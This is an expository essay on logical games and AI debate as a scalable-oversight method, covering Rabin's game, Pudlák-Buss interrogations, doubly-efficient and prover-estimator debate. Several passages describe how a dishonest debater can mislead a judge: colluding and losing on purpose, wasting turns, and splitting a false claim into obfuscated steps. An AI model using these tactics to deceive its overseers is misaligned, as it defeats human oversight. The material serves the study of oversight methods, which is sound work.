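The claim is obviously true, so the verifier has a winning strategy. But the best setting can be very hard to find, and a verifier who fails to find it may lose, so a loss is evidence about the player rather than the claim. The organiser, like the judge in an AI debate, has the easy job of counting conditions. Checking that no better setting exists may take a great deal of work.

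When a claim is true, every sensible participant wants to be the verifier. If two participants want the same side, they play twice, each taking the other side once. A player forced to attack a true claim may have had no chance of winning, so the organiser does not count the loss against them. Abdelmeged calls a loss a fault only if the player had chosen that side. The same distinction is useful in AI debate. In the experiment with handwritten digits, one player had to argue for a wrong digit. Its losses show little about its skill, but if it wins, the honest player or the judge made a mistake.

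In *SCG Court* (2013), Abdelmeged and Lieberherr estimate whether a claim is true by having participants vote on it and defend their votes in a game. They rate each participant's strength between 0 and 1 from the results of earlier games. Each claim has a score T for truth and a score F for falsity. A participant who takes a side adds their strength to that side's score. After the game, the loser's strength is also added to the score for the winner's side, on the theory that the loser tried hard to avoid losing, while the winner may not have had to try.

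Suppose a verifier of strength 0.9 beats a falsifier of strength 0.6. Then T = 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and F = 0.6. Abdelmeged and Lieberherr calculate

(T − F) / T = (1.5 − 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.6

and interpret the result as a 60% likelihood that the claim is true. This cannot be right in general. If T is only just larger than F, the formula gives a likelihood close to zero, although the evidence is almost evenly balanced and slightly favours the claim. The number is better understood as a measure of how one-sided the evidence is.

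A group can also misjudge a claim. Abdelmeged and Lieberherr expected that a class might rate a false claim as probably true because no student knew how to refute it. The teacher would then have to join the game or explain the refutation. They compared a strong player defending a false claim to a chess grandmaster who plays many weak opponents at once and wins from a lost position. They thought this would be uncommon, because the next opponent might be another grandmaster.

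Abdelmeged and Lieberherr had used versions of the game in courses since 2007. In an algorithms course in spring 2012, students worked together to find the inputs on which a well-known matching algorithm takes longest. The two researchers doubted that the class would have done as well without the game, but they report no comparison with a class that didn't use it.

### Losing on purpose

Tournament participants can also help each other by losing deliberately. Even in anonymous games, they can recognise friends, for example by their choice of variable names, and one person can enter under several identities. Abdelmeged imagines a tournament about a true claim with three players, here called Ann, Ben and Cal. All three choose to be the verifier and know the winning strategy. Each pair plays twice, swapping sides for the second game. Cal plays perfectly against Ann but deliberately loses to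 Ben when Cal is the verifier.

| Player | Wins | Losses | Wins against a player on their chosen side | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ann has made no mistakes, but Ben ranks above her by every measure except faults. Abdelmeged explained this with a proof about rankings in which a win never harms a player and a loss never helps. If players also cannot fall behind a rival because of games they did not play in or lost on a forced side, then the relative rank of any two players must depend only on the games in which one of them committed a fault.

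Counting faults protects Ann, but it gives players little reason to attack well, because a player who never exposes anyone's mistakes can rank as high as one who exposes many. Abdelmeged and Lieberherr noted in *SCG Court* that two participants could always agree with each other and then go easy on each other in their games. Neither would gain anything from this if the organiser gave points for exposing faults. But if the organiser counted only faults, both would keep clean records, and a false claim they both supported would look well tested.

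### When perfect debaters mislead the judge

A debate can also go wrong without any slips or collusion. Kovařík and Carey assume that the debaters play perfectly and ask when a judge with limited patience will reach the truth. In their feature debate model, a long list of features describes the world, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The debaters know the whole list. Each states an answer, then they take turns revealing N features each. They do not lie about features, because the judge could check. The judge updates an estimate by the rules of probability and favours the debater whose answer is closer to the final estimate.

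If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. If it depends on even one more, the result can be completely wrong.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose Alice correctly says that all ten parts of a machine work, and Bob says that at least one doesn't. The judge initially gives each part an even chance of working, independently of the others, and each debater can reveal five facts. Alice shows that five parts work, and Bob reveals facts that have nothing to do with the machine. The judge gives the other five parts a 1 in 32 chance of all working, so Bob wins.

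Under Hintikka's rule for "and", Bob would have lost. He would have had to claim that a particular part was broken, and the judge would have needed to check only that part. The judge in feature debate also ignores why the debaters revealed what they did. A shrewder judge would reason that Bob knew the state of all ten parts and would have shown a broken one if one existed. Irving and colleagues rely on this kind of inference when they treat one path as evidence about the whole tree.

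Other questions are unstable. If the question is whether the number of working parts is odd, the judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every part. But if the judge believes that working parts are rare, each time the debaters reveal one, the judge feels sure that there are no more and switches from one confident answer to the opposite one.

A debater can also waste the other's turns. Bob mentions an unlikely problem, such as a late passport, and Alice has to use a turn to give an equally unlikely solution, such as an expedited service. The exchange doesn't change the judge's estimate, but Alice has one turn fewer for her own case. If Bob raises enough such problems, or ones that take several turns to answer, he can keep her busy until the debate ends.

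Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for some of these failures by repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed. In their model, the possible error is at least half the difference between the judge's final estimates in the two orders, so a large difference is a bad sign. The judge can still be wrong when the difference is small, as in the machine example, where the judge reaches the same wrong conclusion in either order.

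Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each argument then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the order does not matter and each debater uses their strongest arguments. If both present their strongest arguments first, the judge can stop once the trailing debater can no longer catch up. But a limit on turns favours a side with a few strong arguments over one with many moderate ones. Suppose the odds start even and each unit of strength doubles them. Alice has arguments of strength 3, 2 and 1, while Bob has four of strength 2. With two turns each, the odds end at 2 to 1 for Alice, but if both present all their arguments, the odds end at 4 to 1 for Bob.

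| Arguments allowed on each side | Alice's total minus Bob's | Judge's probability that Alice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 20% |

The complete evidence gives Alice a 20% chance of being right, but she wins a debate in which each side makes only one or two arguments. The debaters make no mistakes, and everything they tell the judge is true.

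### Handing over the whole strategy

For some claims, a debater can give the judge a whole winning strategy instead of a single play. In Lorenzen's game, a winning strategy amounts to a proof, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A checked proof covers every attack an opponent could have made, so no opponent is needed. It also doesn't matter whether the system that wrote the proof is honest or how it found the proof. In 2026, AI systems write machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results.

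A complete strategy is useful only if it is short enough to write down. Alice could give the judge all 31 figures for the numbers from 0 to 15, but no computer could store the corresponding table for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. She would need a proof that covers many cases at once, as Lorenzen's proponent does when she defends a claim about a new name. Some true totals may have no proof of manageable length. A debate can still produce a verdict in those cases if the debaters can find the right moves.

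Someone also has to translate the question into the formal language. If the translation accidentally defines a prime as an odd number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself, it leaves out 2. A program could then correctly verify a proof that there are five primes from 0 to 15, although there are six, because the proof answers a different question. For most questions people want to ask an AI system, such as where to go on holiday, nobody has a formal translation.

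## How hard it is to find the winning moves

Zermelo's theorem guarantees one side a winning strategy, but that strategy can be hard to find. Marking every position by working backwards from the end of the game would take far too long for chess, and would never finish for a game with infinitely many positions.

### A three-move game that no program can win

In 1957 the logician Michael Rabin described a game of only three moves in which one player has a winning strategy but no computer program can carry it out. Suppes (1958) explains it in a short review. Both players know a function g from whole numbers to whole numbers, which a program can compute. If we call the players Abelard and Eloise, the game goes like this:

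1. Abelard picks a number i.
2. Eloise sees i and picks a number j.
3. Abelard sees j and picks a number k. He wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise Eloise wins.

Eloise wins if i + j is a number that g never takes as a value, because then no k will help Abelard. Rabin chose a g that misses infinitely many numbers. However large i is, g misses some number at least as large, so Eloise always has a winning j. But no program can compute a winning j for every i. If one could, we could run it for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the sums i + j would give us a list of infinitely many numbers that g misses, which no program can produce for this g.

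Short descriptions provide an example. Let g list every number that some program less than half as long as the number can print. A number made of a million 1s is on the list, but most numbers are not, because there are far too few short programs to print them. Eloise has to name a number at least as large as i that no short program prints, and Abelard wins if he can produce a short program that prints it. If Eloise used a program to choose her number, Abelard could pick a huge i that is easy to describe, such as 10 to the power of a million. Her program and the description of i would together form a short program that prints her number, so Abelard would win.

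Suppes also reports that if the players meet repeatedly and Eloise always uses the same program, Abelard can find a way to beat it after finitely many plays. He can try one i after another, record the sums i + j, and compare them with a growing list of the values of g. Eventually one of the sums appears on the list, and from then on he repeats the corresponding moves.

Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, examined how uncomputable such strategies can be. Logicians rank uncomputable functions by level in the hyperarithmetical hierarchy. Every game like Rabin's has a winning strategy somewhere in this hierarchy, but no single level is high enough for all of them.

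Rabin's game is also Hintikka's game for the sentence ∀i∃j∀k (g(k) ≠ i + j), which is true of the whole numbers. To make sense of constructive mathematics, Hintikka proposed that only computable strategies should count. The sentence is then neither true nor false, because Eloise has no computable winning strategy and Abelard has no winning strategy of any kind. "A or not A" therefore fails for this sentence, as it does in Brouwer's logic, even though both players see every move.

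The proposal brings truth closer to what players can do, but not close enough for AI debate, because a strategy counts as computable even if each move takes a billion years to work out.

### How hard it is to tell who wins

In Lorenzen's game, the proponent of a valid formula has a winning strategy. How hard it is to find out whether a formula is valid depends on the logic:

| Logic | Difficulty of deciding validity |
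|---|---|
| Classical, without "every" and "some" | coNP-complete |
| Intuitionistic, without "every" and "some" | PSPACE-complete |
| Either logic, with "every" and "some" | undecidable |

"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. In coNP, every "no" answer has a short justification. For validity in classical logic, the justification is a combination of truth values that makes the formula false, which anyone can check quickly. Showing that no such combination exists seems harder, since 30 atomic statements already allow over a billion combinations. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works for every formula, or proved that there isn't one.

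Richard Statman proved the intuitionistic result in 1979. It puts the problem in the same class as the questions a debate can settle under perfect play. When formulas can contain "every" and "some", no program can decide validity. As a result, Pudlák points out in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998), no computable function of a formula limits how long its proof may have to be.

Even without "every" and "some", proofs may have to be very long. Pudlák cites a theorem by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow that some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every classically valid formula if and only if NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. If they are right, every proof system leaves some valid formulas without a proof short enough for a judge to use.

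Winning moves are even harder to find in Lorenzen's game, because its winning strategies correspond to proofs without lemmas. In logic with "every" and "some", removing the lemmas can make a proof much longer. Pudlák notes that the growth can exceed any bound built from a fixed number of repeated exponentials, such as 2^(2^n). A theorem with a one-page proof may therefore have no winning strategy small enough to store on any computer.

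### Catching a liar with few questions

These results are about deciding who is right. AI debate also relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claimed when they proposed the method in 2018. They saw that this could fail if one debater was much stronger than the other. Besides self-play, they suggested showing each debater the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it works, which would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater might then know that its opponent is lying without being able to show it, and a game from logic separates these two abilities clearly.

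*How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) describes a game about tautologies, formulas that are true under every combination of truth values. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games* (Ben-Sasson and Harsha, 2010) presents it as a trial. The defendant, Sam, claims to know truth values that make a certain tautology false. The prosecutor, Pavel, asks him whether various formulas are true under those values, and Sam answers yes or no. Pavel wins when Sam's answers conflict with the definition of a logical word, which is the only kind of conflict the jury has to understand.

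Suppose Sam says that "a or not a" is false. Pavel asks whether "a" is true and then whether "not a" is true. If Sam says yes to either, he contradicts his first statement. If he says no to both, he violates the definition of "not".

For a longer formula, Pavel could ask about every part, but that may take a great many questions. If he has a proof, he can search it by halving. Say the proof has eight lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a simple rule, and the last line is the tautology. The questioning might go as follows:

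| Pavel's question | Sam's answer |
|---|---|
| Is line 8 true? | no, as he has already claimed |
| Are lines 1 to 4 all true? | yes |
| Are lines 1 to 6 all true? | no |
| Are lines 1 to 5 all true? | yes |

Sam accepts the first five lines and rejects line 6. Suppose line 5 is "if line 2, then line 6", so that line 6 follows from lines 2 and 5. Pavel asks about the three lines one by one. To agree with his earlier answers, Sam has to say that lines 2 and 5 are true and line 6 is false, which violates the definition of "if". If line 6 is instead an axiom such as "A or not A", Pavel can catch him with a few questions about its parts. Because Sam rejects the last line, there is always a first line that he rejects.

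For a proof of n lines, the search takes about log₂ n questions, which is about 10 for a thousand lines and 20 for a million. Exposing the contradiction at the end takes a few more.

Pudlák and Buss also showed that short interrogations can be turned into proofs. Suppose Pavel has a plan that always catches Sam within r questions. Sam has two possible answers to each question, so the trial can go at most 2ʳ ways, all ending in a contradiction. If the last question on one of these paths is about a formula B, both "yes" and "no" contradict Sam's earlier answers. Since B must be true or false, those earlier answers were already contradictory. We can remove the other questions in the same way until only Sam's opening claim remains. That claim must therefore contradict itself, which proves the tautology. The resulting proof has size about 2ʳ, so the number of questions Pavel needs is roughly the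 logarithm of the size of the shortest proof.

Ben-Sasson and Harsha used this connection to show how long a liar can avoid contradicting himself. In their example, Sam claims in effect that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes with no two sharing, which is impossible. Pavel may ask only about formulas of limited depth, in which "or" and "not" alternate at most a fixed number of times. Sam answers each question by deciding where a few more pigeons sit and leaving the rest open. Any n pigeons fit into n holes, so if he places k pigeons per answer, his answers stay consistent for about n/k questions. Every proof that uses only such formulas must therefore be extremely long.

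Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that the pigeonhole principle has short proofs once the limit on depth is removed, so Pavel can then catch Sam quickly. How long a liar can avoid being caught therefore depends partly on the language the questioner has to use. A debater who has to use terms that a lay judge understands may face a similar handicap.

The game partly supports the 2018 claim, because refuting a lie takes very few questions, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. But Pavel needs the proof before he starts. If he has only heard from a reliable source that the formula is a tautology, he knows that Sam is lying but not what to ask. His questions can also be as long as the proof, since "Are lines 1 to 500,000 all true?" contains all those lines when written out in full.

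### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters could exploit this gap. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that neither side can locate the faulty one, even if both know the conclusion is wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Bob can show that it isn't without finding a factor. For any odd prime p, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64. This calculation does not reveal what the factors are. Alice now argues as follows:

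- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

If both claims were true, 91 would be prime, because every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root. Bob therefore knows that one of them is false, and he can find out which by trying numbers until he reaches 7. But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring competition. A test like Bob's quickly shows that it is composite, yet nobody has published its factors. If Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the smaller factor, he could find that factor in about a thousand halvings. So unless he can factor the number, he cannot reliably tell which of Alice's claims to dispute.

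Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work for long, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely and that neither debater can check. She asserts A and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, so exactly one of them is false. She then defends each in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. This gives her four claims:

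| Alice's claim | It is the only false one if |
|---|---|
| B → A | A is false and B is true |
| (B → A) → A | A and B are both false |
| C → (A → F) | A and C are both true |
| (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) | A is true and C is false |

If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. If Alice keeps splitting claims, there are 1,024 after ten rounds, and a judge who checks one at random finds it true 1,023 times out of 1,024. In Hintikka's game, the falsifier's winning strategy is to choose the false half at every "and". Bob has the same strategy in principle but can't carry it out, because he doesn't know whether A, B and C are true.

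Barnes and Christiano believed that such arguments were possible for all the physics problems they had used in their debates. To construct one, a debater looks for a statement that is probably true if their answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if their answer is wrong. After doing this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

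Bob could tell the judge to distrust long arguments in which everything depends on every step, but honest arguments often look like that too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Each had 20 to 30 steps with much of the argument still missing, and in one of them the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. A dishonest critic can attack such an argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic does with an obfuscated one.

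They concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust debate only for problems in a class called MA. For these problems, one side can write out a complete argument of reasonable length, and the judge can check it using some random choices. MA is much smaller than PSPACE. It also leaves out a lot of what experts know, since people often learn from long experience which answers are right without being able to prove it to a layperson.

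A long argument is still safe if its conclusion can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong, because a random check then has a fair chance of finding an error. For other arguments, the debaters need to be able to go through every step. Each of the two main replies to the problem builds on one of these cases.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, limits the honest debater to not much more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge to a few human judgements. Under these limits, the honest debater has to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

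In the simplest version, both debaters receive instructions for a computation, some steps of which ask for a human judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The theorem is that, for a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

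Obfuscation fails here because Alice can't choose how to divide up the problem. Bob only has to follow the instructions himself and look for the first place where Alice's work differs from his. Alice may still propose a solution, as long as there are fixed instructions for checking it.

Human judgements vary, so a second version handles uncertain answers. When the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, the instructions tell Alice to collect studies and leave out those with obvious flaws. At each such decision, she states how likely a person is to find a flaw, say 75%, and the debaters settle the decision by drawing a random number together. If Bob thinks her figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts that one question to many human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob never stops her, her final answer stands.

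The correct side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate increases its chances. (The researchers checked a variant of this proof in Lean.) But the theorem assumes that small errors do not add up too much. If the probabilities for individual judgements change by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K². In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps, and the method saves no human judgements.

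With K = 1, the published protocol requires a fixed but large number of judgements of the disputed step, about 20 million. The aim was to prove that a fixed number is enough, and a practical version would need far fewer.

The more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out her whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the written argument may be too long for the AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to go back to exploring only part of the argument, and the obfuscation problem would return.

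### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate and give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the faulty step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question, and Bob, the estimator, states a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into smaller ones.
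3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which of the smaller claims count as true for now, and this determines whether the larger claim does. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues from step 2.
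6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Consider Alice's four claims in support of F again. Under the older rules, Bob had to dispute one of them. If he guessed, he would choose a true claim three times out of four and lose. Now he says that F is certainly false, that exactly one of the four claims is false, and that each has a 75% chance of being true. These figures are consistent, so Alice can't gain from a conflict between them. She picks a claim and says that 75% is too low. If the claim is true she gains 0.25, and if it is false she loses 0.75. On average she gets

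0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

To make a profit, she would have to know better than Bob which claims are true. If neither of them knows where the mistake is, she gains nothing by hiding it.

### When small doubts add up

Bob can use the same method dishonestly against a true argument. Suppose Alice gives ten steps, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it. By his figures her conclusion is certainly wrong, yet he is off by only 10 percentage points on any step she picks, so her true argument looks just like a false one with a single hidden mistake.

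Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, no matter how the errors are correlated. The argument is ρ-stable if the larger claim then changes with probability at most ρε. In the ten-step argument, a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

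Arguments from many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose Alice claims that most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do. Bob has to overturn two of the eight to remove the majority. He can divide the eight into four pairs and say that one pair, chosen at random, is flawed. Each of the eight then has a 25% chance of being flawed, and the majority is certain to be gone, so ρ is 4. Bob can't be certain of removing the majority if every study's chance of being flawed is below 25%. The larger the majority, the lower ρ becomes.

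The protocol offsets Bob's advantage by multiplying the stakes by ρ in every round. If he starts with a false estimate and moves towards the truth in small steps, he loses more in the later rounds than he gained in the earlier ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

For a debate with d rounds before the final judgement, the theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
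- For every Alice, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions that she answers correctly and η is a small margin.

With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/64. If she is right about only 70% of the questions, Bob can limit her to 0.7/64 plus the margin. Honesty therefore earns her more, as long as the margin is small enough. These are averages over many questions, so a wrong answer may still have the higher payoff in a single debate.

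The second part doesn't assume stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she may lose even though she is right, but this doesn't help false arguments win. That makes it the safer kind of failure, though it can exclude many correct arguments. Many mathematical proofs depend on every step, and the meaning of a contract can depend on a single comma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use the new protocol for the rest.

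Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If Bob picked one of 12 smaller claims at random in each of five rounds, he would follow a single hidden mistake to the end in about one of every 250,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the theorem suggests that a useful training signal appears after roughly 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates.

Bob's effort is harder to assess. The upper bound on his size includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims, but about 69 billion for the 12 drug studies. The bound also grows as the margin η shrinks. The theorem's "comparable effort" can therefore mean a very large size, although a trained network might do well with far less.

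In July 2026 a revised version of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun had found and repaired. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a claim is given the answers to others. The new one limits the overall probability that each claim is wrong. Chen, Li and Xun also showed that the new condition matches fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of how easily changes to the inputs of a yes-or-no function can alter its output. Theorists can therefore use existing results to find out which kinds of argument are stable.

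### Finding Bob

The proof that a suitable Bob exists builds him step by step. Each step looks for a way Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, and adjusts them to remove it. This takes few enough steps to keep Bob small. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute, so nobody can follow the construction in practice. As in Rabin's game, a winning strategy exists but nobody can use it in practice. Here the difficulty lies in finding the strategy, because Bob's, unlike Eloise's, is easy enough to carry out once somebody has it.

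The theorem guarantees that for every Alice there is a Bob who can counter her, but the same Bob may fail against a different Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for each change to Alice, so that he has a chance to adapt before she learns from the result.

It is an open question whether ordinary training would produce a player that finds the winning moves. UK AISI researchers examined this in 2025 while sketching a safety argument for an AI system trained with this debate protocol. Their best theoretical evidence was that fast methods exist for solving games of this type when all the strategies can be listed in a table, which is impossible for neural networks. They also worried that training might get stuck before it reached good play, and that a model might have difficulty turning what it has learned from experience into step-by-step arguments.

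## Why the players play, and what winning means

A player also needs a reason to look for the winning moves. Logicians usually assume that both players want to win. This assumption is enough for the mathematics, since no proof depends on why anyone plays, but not for using the game to explain what truth or validity is.

### The Dawkins question

Hodges and Väänänen argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Eloise's wish to win explains nothing unless we know what she achieves by winning. There should be a realistic story in which somebody is trying to do something we can understand, and doing it is the same as winning the game. They call this the Dawkins question, after the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asked in 1982 whose good the players in evolutionary games act for.

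In lectures published in 1973, Hintikka asked why the players of his own game play. He answered that Eloise is "Myself", looking for an object, and Abelard is a hostile Nature that can never be relied on to present it. Hodges and Väänänen object that Nature's hostility makes no difference, because a winning strategy has to work against every choice, whether it comes from an enemy, a friend or a pair of dice. They also object that nothing in the game corresponds to looking. If the sentence is "every door has a key that opens it", Abelard picks a door and Eloise has to name a key that opens it, but no rule describes how she finds one. They suggest thinking of her winning strategy as a kind of proof that the sentence is true.

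The meaning of winning matters more for Lorenzen's games, because he claimed that they justified both intuitionistic and classical logic. Hodges and Väänänen object that he never said what the proponent gains by winning. They also find it odd that some of his "attacks" help the person attacked. In their example, a student has to prove "A and B" in an oral examination, and the examiner picks one half and asks her to prove that. This makes her task smaller, yet Lorenzen would call it an attack. They think he failed to distinguish several things a person can do in an argument, such as stating, assuming, conceding, querying and attacking.

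Two other games show that a game's rules and its players' motives can be independent. The players of the medieval *obligationes* had a clear aim but, on Hodges and Väänänen's view, no fixed rules. Forcing games, which logicians use to construct infinite structures, have exact rules but no real opponents. Hodges and Väänänen compare them to infinitely many builders working on one house, each with a task such as installing a bath or wallpapering the hall. To show that a builder can finish her task whatever the others do, we treat her as Eloise and all the others together as Abelard, though none of them wants her to fail. If each builder has a winning strategy, they all win and the house gets built.

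### What a winner has done

Hodges and Krabbe debated the matter in a pair of papers in 2001. Hodges concluded that games offer helpful metaphors but no true analysis of logical notions, and that some of the standard explanations "simply don't work". Krabbe answered that people do argue in Lorenzen's way when they criticise a position on its own terms, as Eloise did with Abelard's beliefs about God. He also proposed a standard for winning a dialogue that requires more than winning one play but less than presenting a complete winning strategy. He thought that rational discussion was plausibly more fundamental than proof. If so, we should explain proofs through discussions, whereas Hodges and Väänänen's suggestion about Hintikka's game reverses that order of explanation.

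Marion (2009), in *Why play logical games*, tries to explain why the players play in terms of what it means to assert something. He finds difficulties in Lorenzen's attempt to base the rules on everyday life, and turns to a theory of assertion developed by the philosophers Michael Dummett and Robert Brandom. Roughly, people who assert something take on a duty to back it up if challenged, and winning means having met that duty.

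The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf has a similar view and illustrates it with an example that Shahid Rahman reproduces in *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules* (2022). A five-year-old runs to his mother and says that he can swim. She says "show me", and he swims. The mother *may* ask, and once she has asked, the child *must* do what he said he could do. In the same way, someone who hears "A or B" may ask which, and the speaker must then choose. The mother isn't hostile, so this account also fits attacks that look like help.

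A general duty to back up one's assertions explains less about the structural rules. Rahman points out that "or" carries the same duty to choose in classical and intuitionistic logic. The general duty doesn't seem to settle whether the speaker may later choose again, as the classical rules allow.

In *Logical Dialogues with Explicit Preference Profiles and Strategy Selection*, Genot and Jacot (2017) start from the players' preferences. Game theorists normally list the players, their possible actions and their preferences, then work out what a rational player would do. Logicians tend to write some of that behaviour into the rules. Chess does this too, since the rule that checkmate ends the game prevents pointless king moves. Could we remove such rules from a logical game and recover them from the players' preferences?

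Two earlier attempts fell short. In 1982 Else Barth and Krabbe proposed that a beaten player should concede because it would be irrational to go on arguing, but they did not say which outcomes the players prefer. A year later Jaakko and Merrill Hintikka attached a penalty to certain new names in a proof, because each is one more thing to remember. But their game had only one real player, with Nature just supplying information. Worse, to minimize the penalty, that player would have had to solve the halting problem of determining whether a given program ever stops, which no program can do in general.

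Genot and Jacot assign preferences to players with limited reasoning ability, and derive from them which moves the players choose and when they stop. Their method covers classical and intuitionistic versions of Lorenzen's game as well as Hintikka's. They keep the particle rules, which only list the available moves. Their account explains why players who want to back up their opening claims would behave as the rules require, but not why they should want to. It therefore complements Krabbe's and Marion's answers but can't replace them.

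### A prover and a sceptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who defended the view that *obligationes* were games, has a different story about proofs. She describes a proof as an exchange between a prover and a sceptic. The prover asks the sceptic to grant some premises for the sake of argument, and then states what follows from them. The sceptic checks each step, and may ask why it follows or offer a counterexample. Rahman gives this illustration, in which the prover claims that "if p, then r" follows from "if p, then q" and "if q, then r":

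| Step | Player | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sceptic | grants both premises and p, and asks for r |
| 2 | prover | offers to get r from "if q, then r", provided the sceptic grants q |
| 3 | sceptic | asks why anyone should grant q |
| 4 | prover | offers to get q from "if p, then q", provided the sceptic grants p |
| 5 | sceptic | asks why anyone should grant p |
| 6 | prover | replies that the sceptic granted it at step 1 |

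The sceptic's questions make the prover's task harder, but in answering them the prover spells out the whole proof. The two compete over each step but share the larger aim of producing an argument that leaves no room for doubt. A sceptic who accepted every step, or who rejected steps he could see were correct, would be no use to the prover.

Dutilh Novaes argues that deduction grew out of real exchanges of this kind, and that the sceptic later became part of the method. Mathematicians who write a proof alone must still include the steps a sceptic would demand, which is why she speaks of a "built-in opponent".

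Rahman agrees that this describes a social practice in which people reason together, but he thinks that, as an account of logic, it relies too heavily on existing proof systems. The prover and the sceptic take their rules from a system such as natural deduction, and the dialogue only adds an interpretation that makes the steps easier to follow. It does not explain what "if" means, as Lorenzen's particle rules were meant to do. A bad move in Dutilh Novaes's game is only a poor use of rules already justified in another way. Rahman also complains that the formal version does not record who granted what. At step 6 the prover relies on the sceptic's concession, but she writes it formally as the axiom "p follows from p", with no sign that it came from the sceptic.

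Rahman prefers Kuno Lorenz's picture of a teacher and a learner who both compete and cooperate from the start. His criticism seems right if the aim is to explain the logical words. It matters much less that the rules come from elsewhere if the aim is to explain why people write proofs the way they do.

### Why AI debate is zero-sum

Training explains why the players in AI debate try to win, so we don't need to give them a motive. It adjusts a network so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely, and "the debater wants to win" is shorthand for the result. But an answer to the Dawkins question must also show that winning is the same as doing what we care about. The people who built the debate want it to produce the truth, but a debater wins whenever the judge rules in its favor.

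Irving and colleagues recognized the problem in their 2018 paper, in a section titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They noted that systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can also learn to fool whatever assigns their rewards.

In the 2018 debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, no agent has to lie, because the agents choose their own answers. A defence lawyer, by contrast, has to argue for the client, and a competitive debater is often given a side. If two agents, Alice and Bob, both think Alaska is the better holiday, both can say so and compete to give the most useful reasons. No player earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. The researchers hoped the contest would bring out subtle points rather than "misleading salesmanship". They also wanted judges to punish a misleading statement once the other side had exposed it, even if that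 left the original question unanswered.

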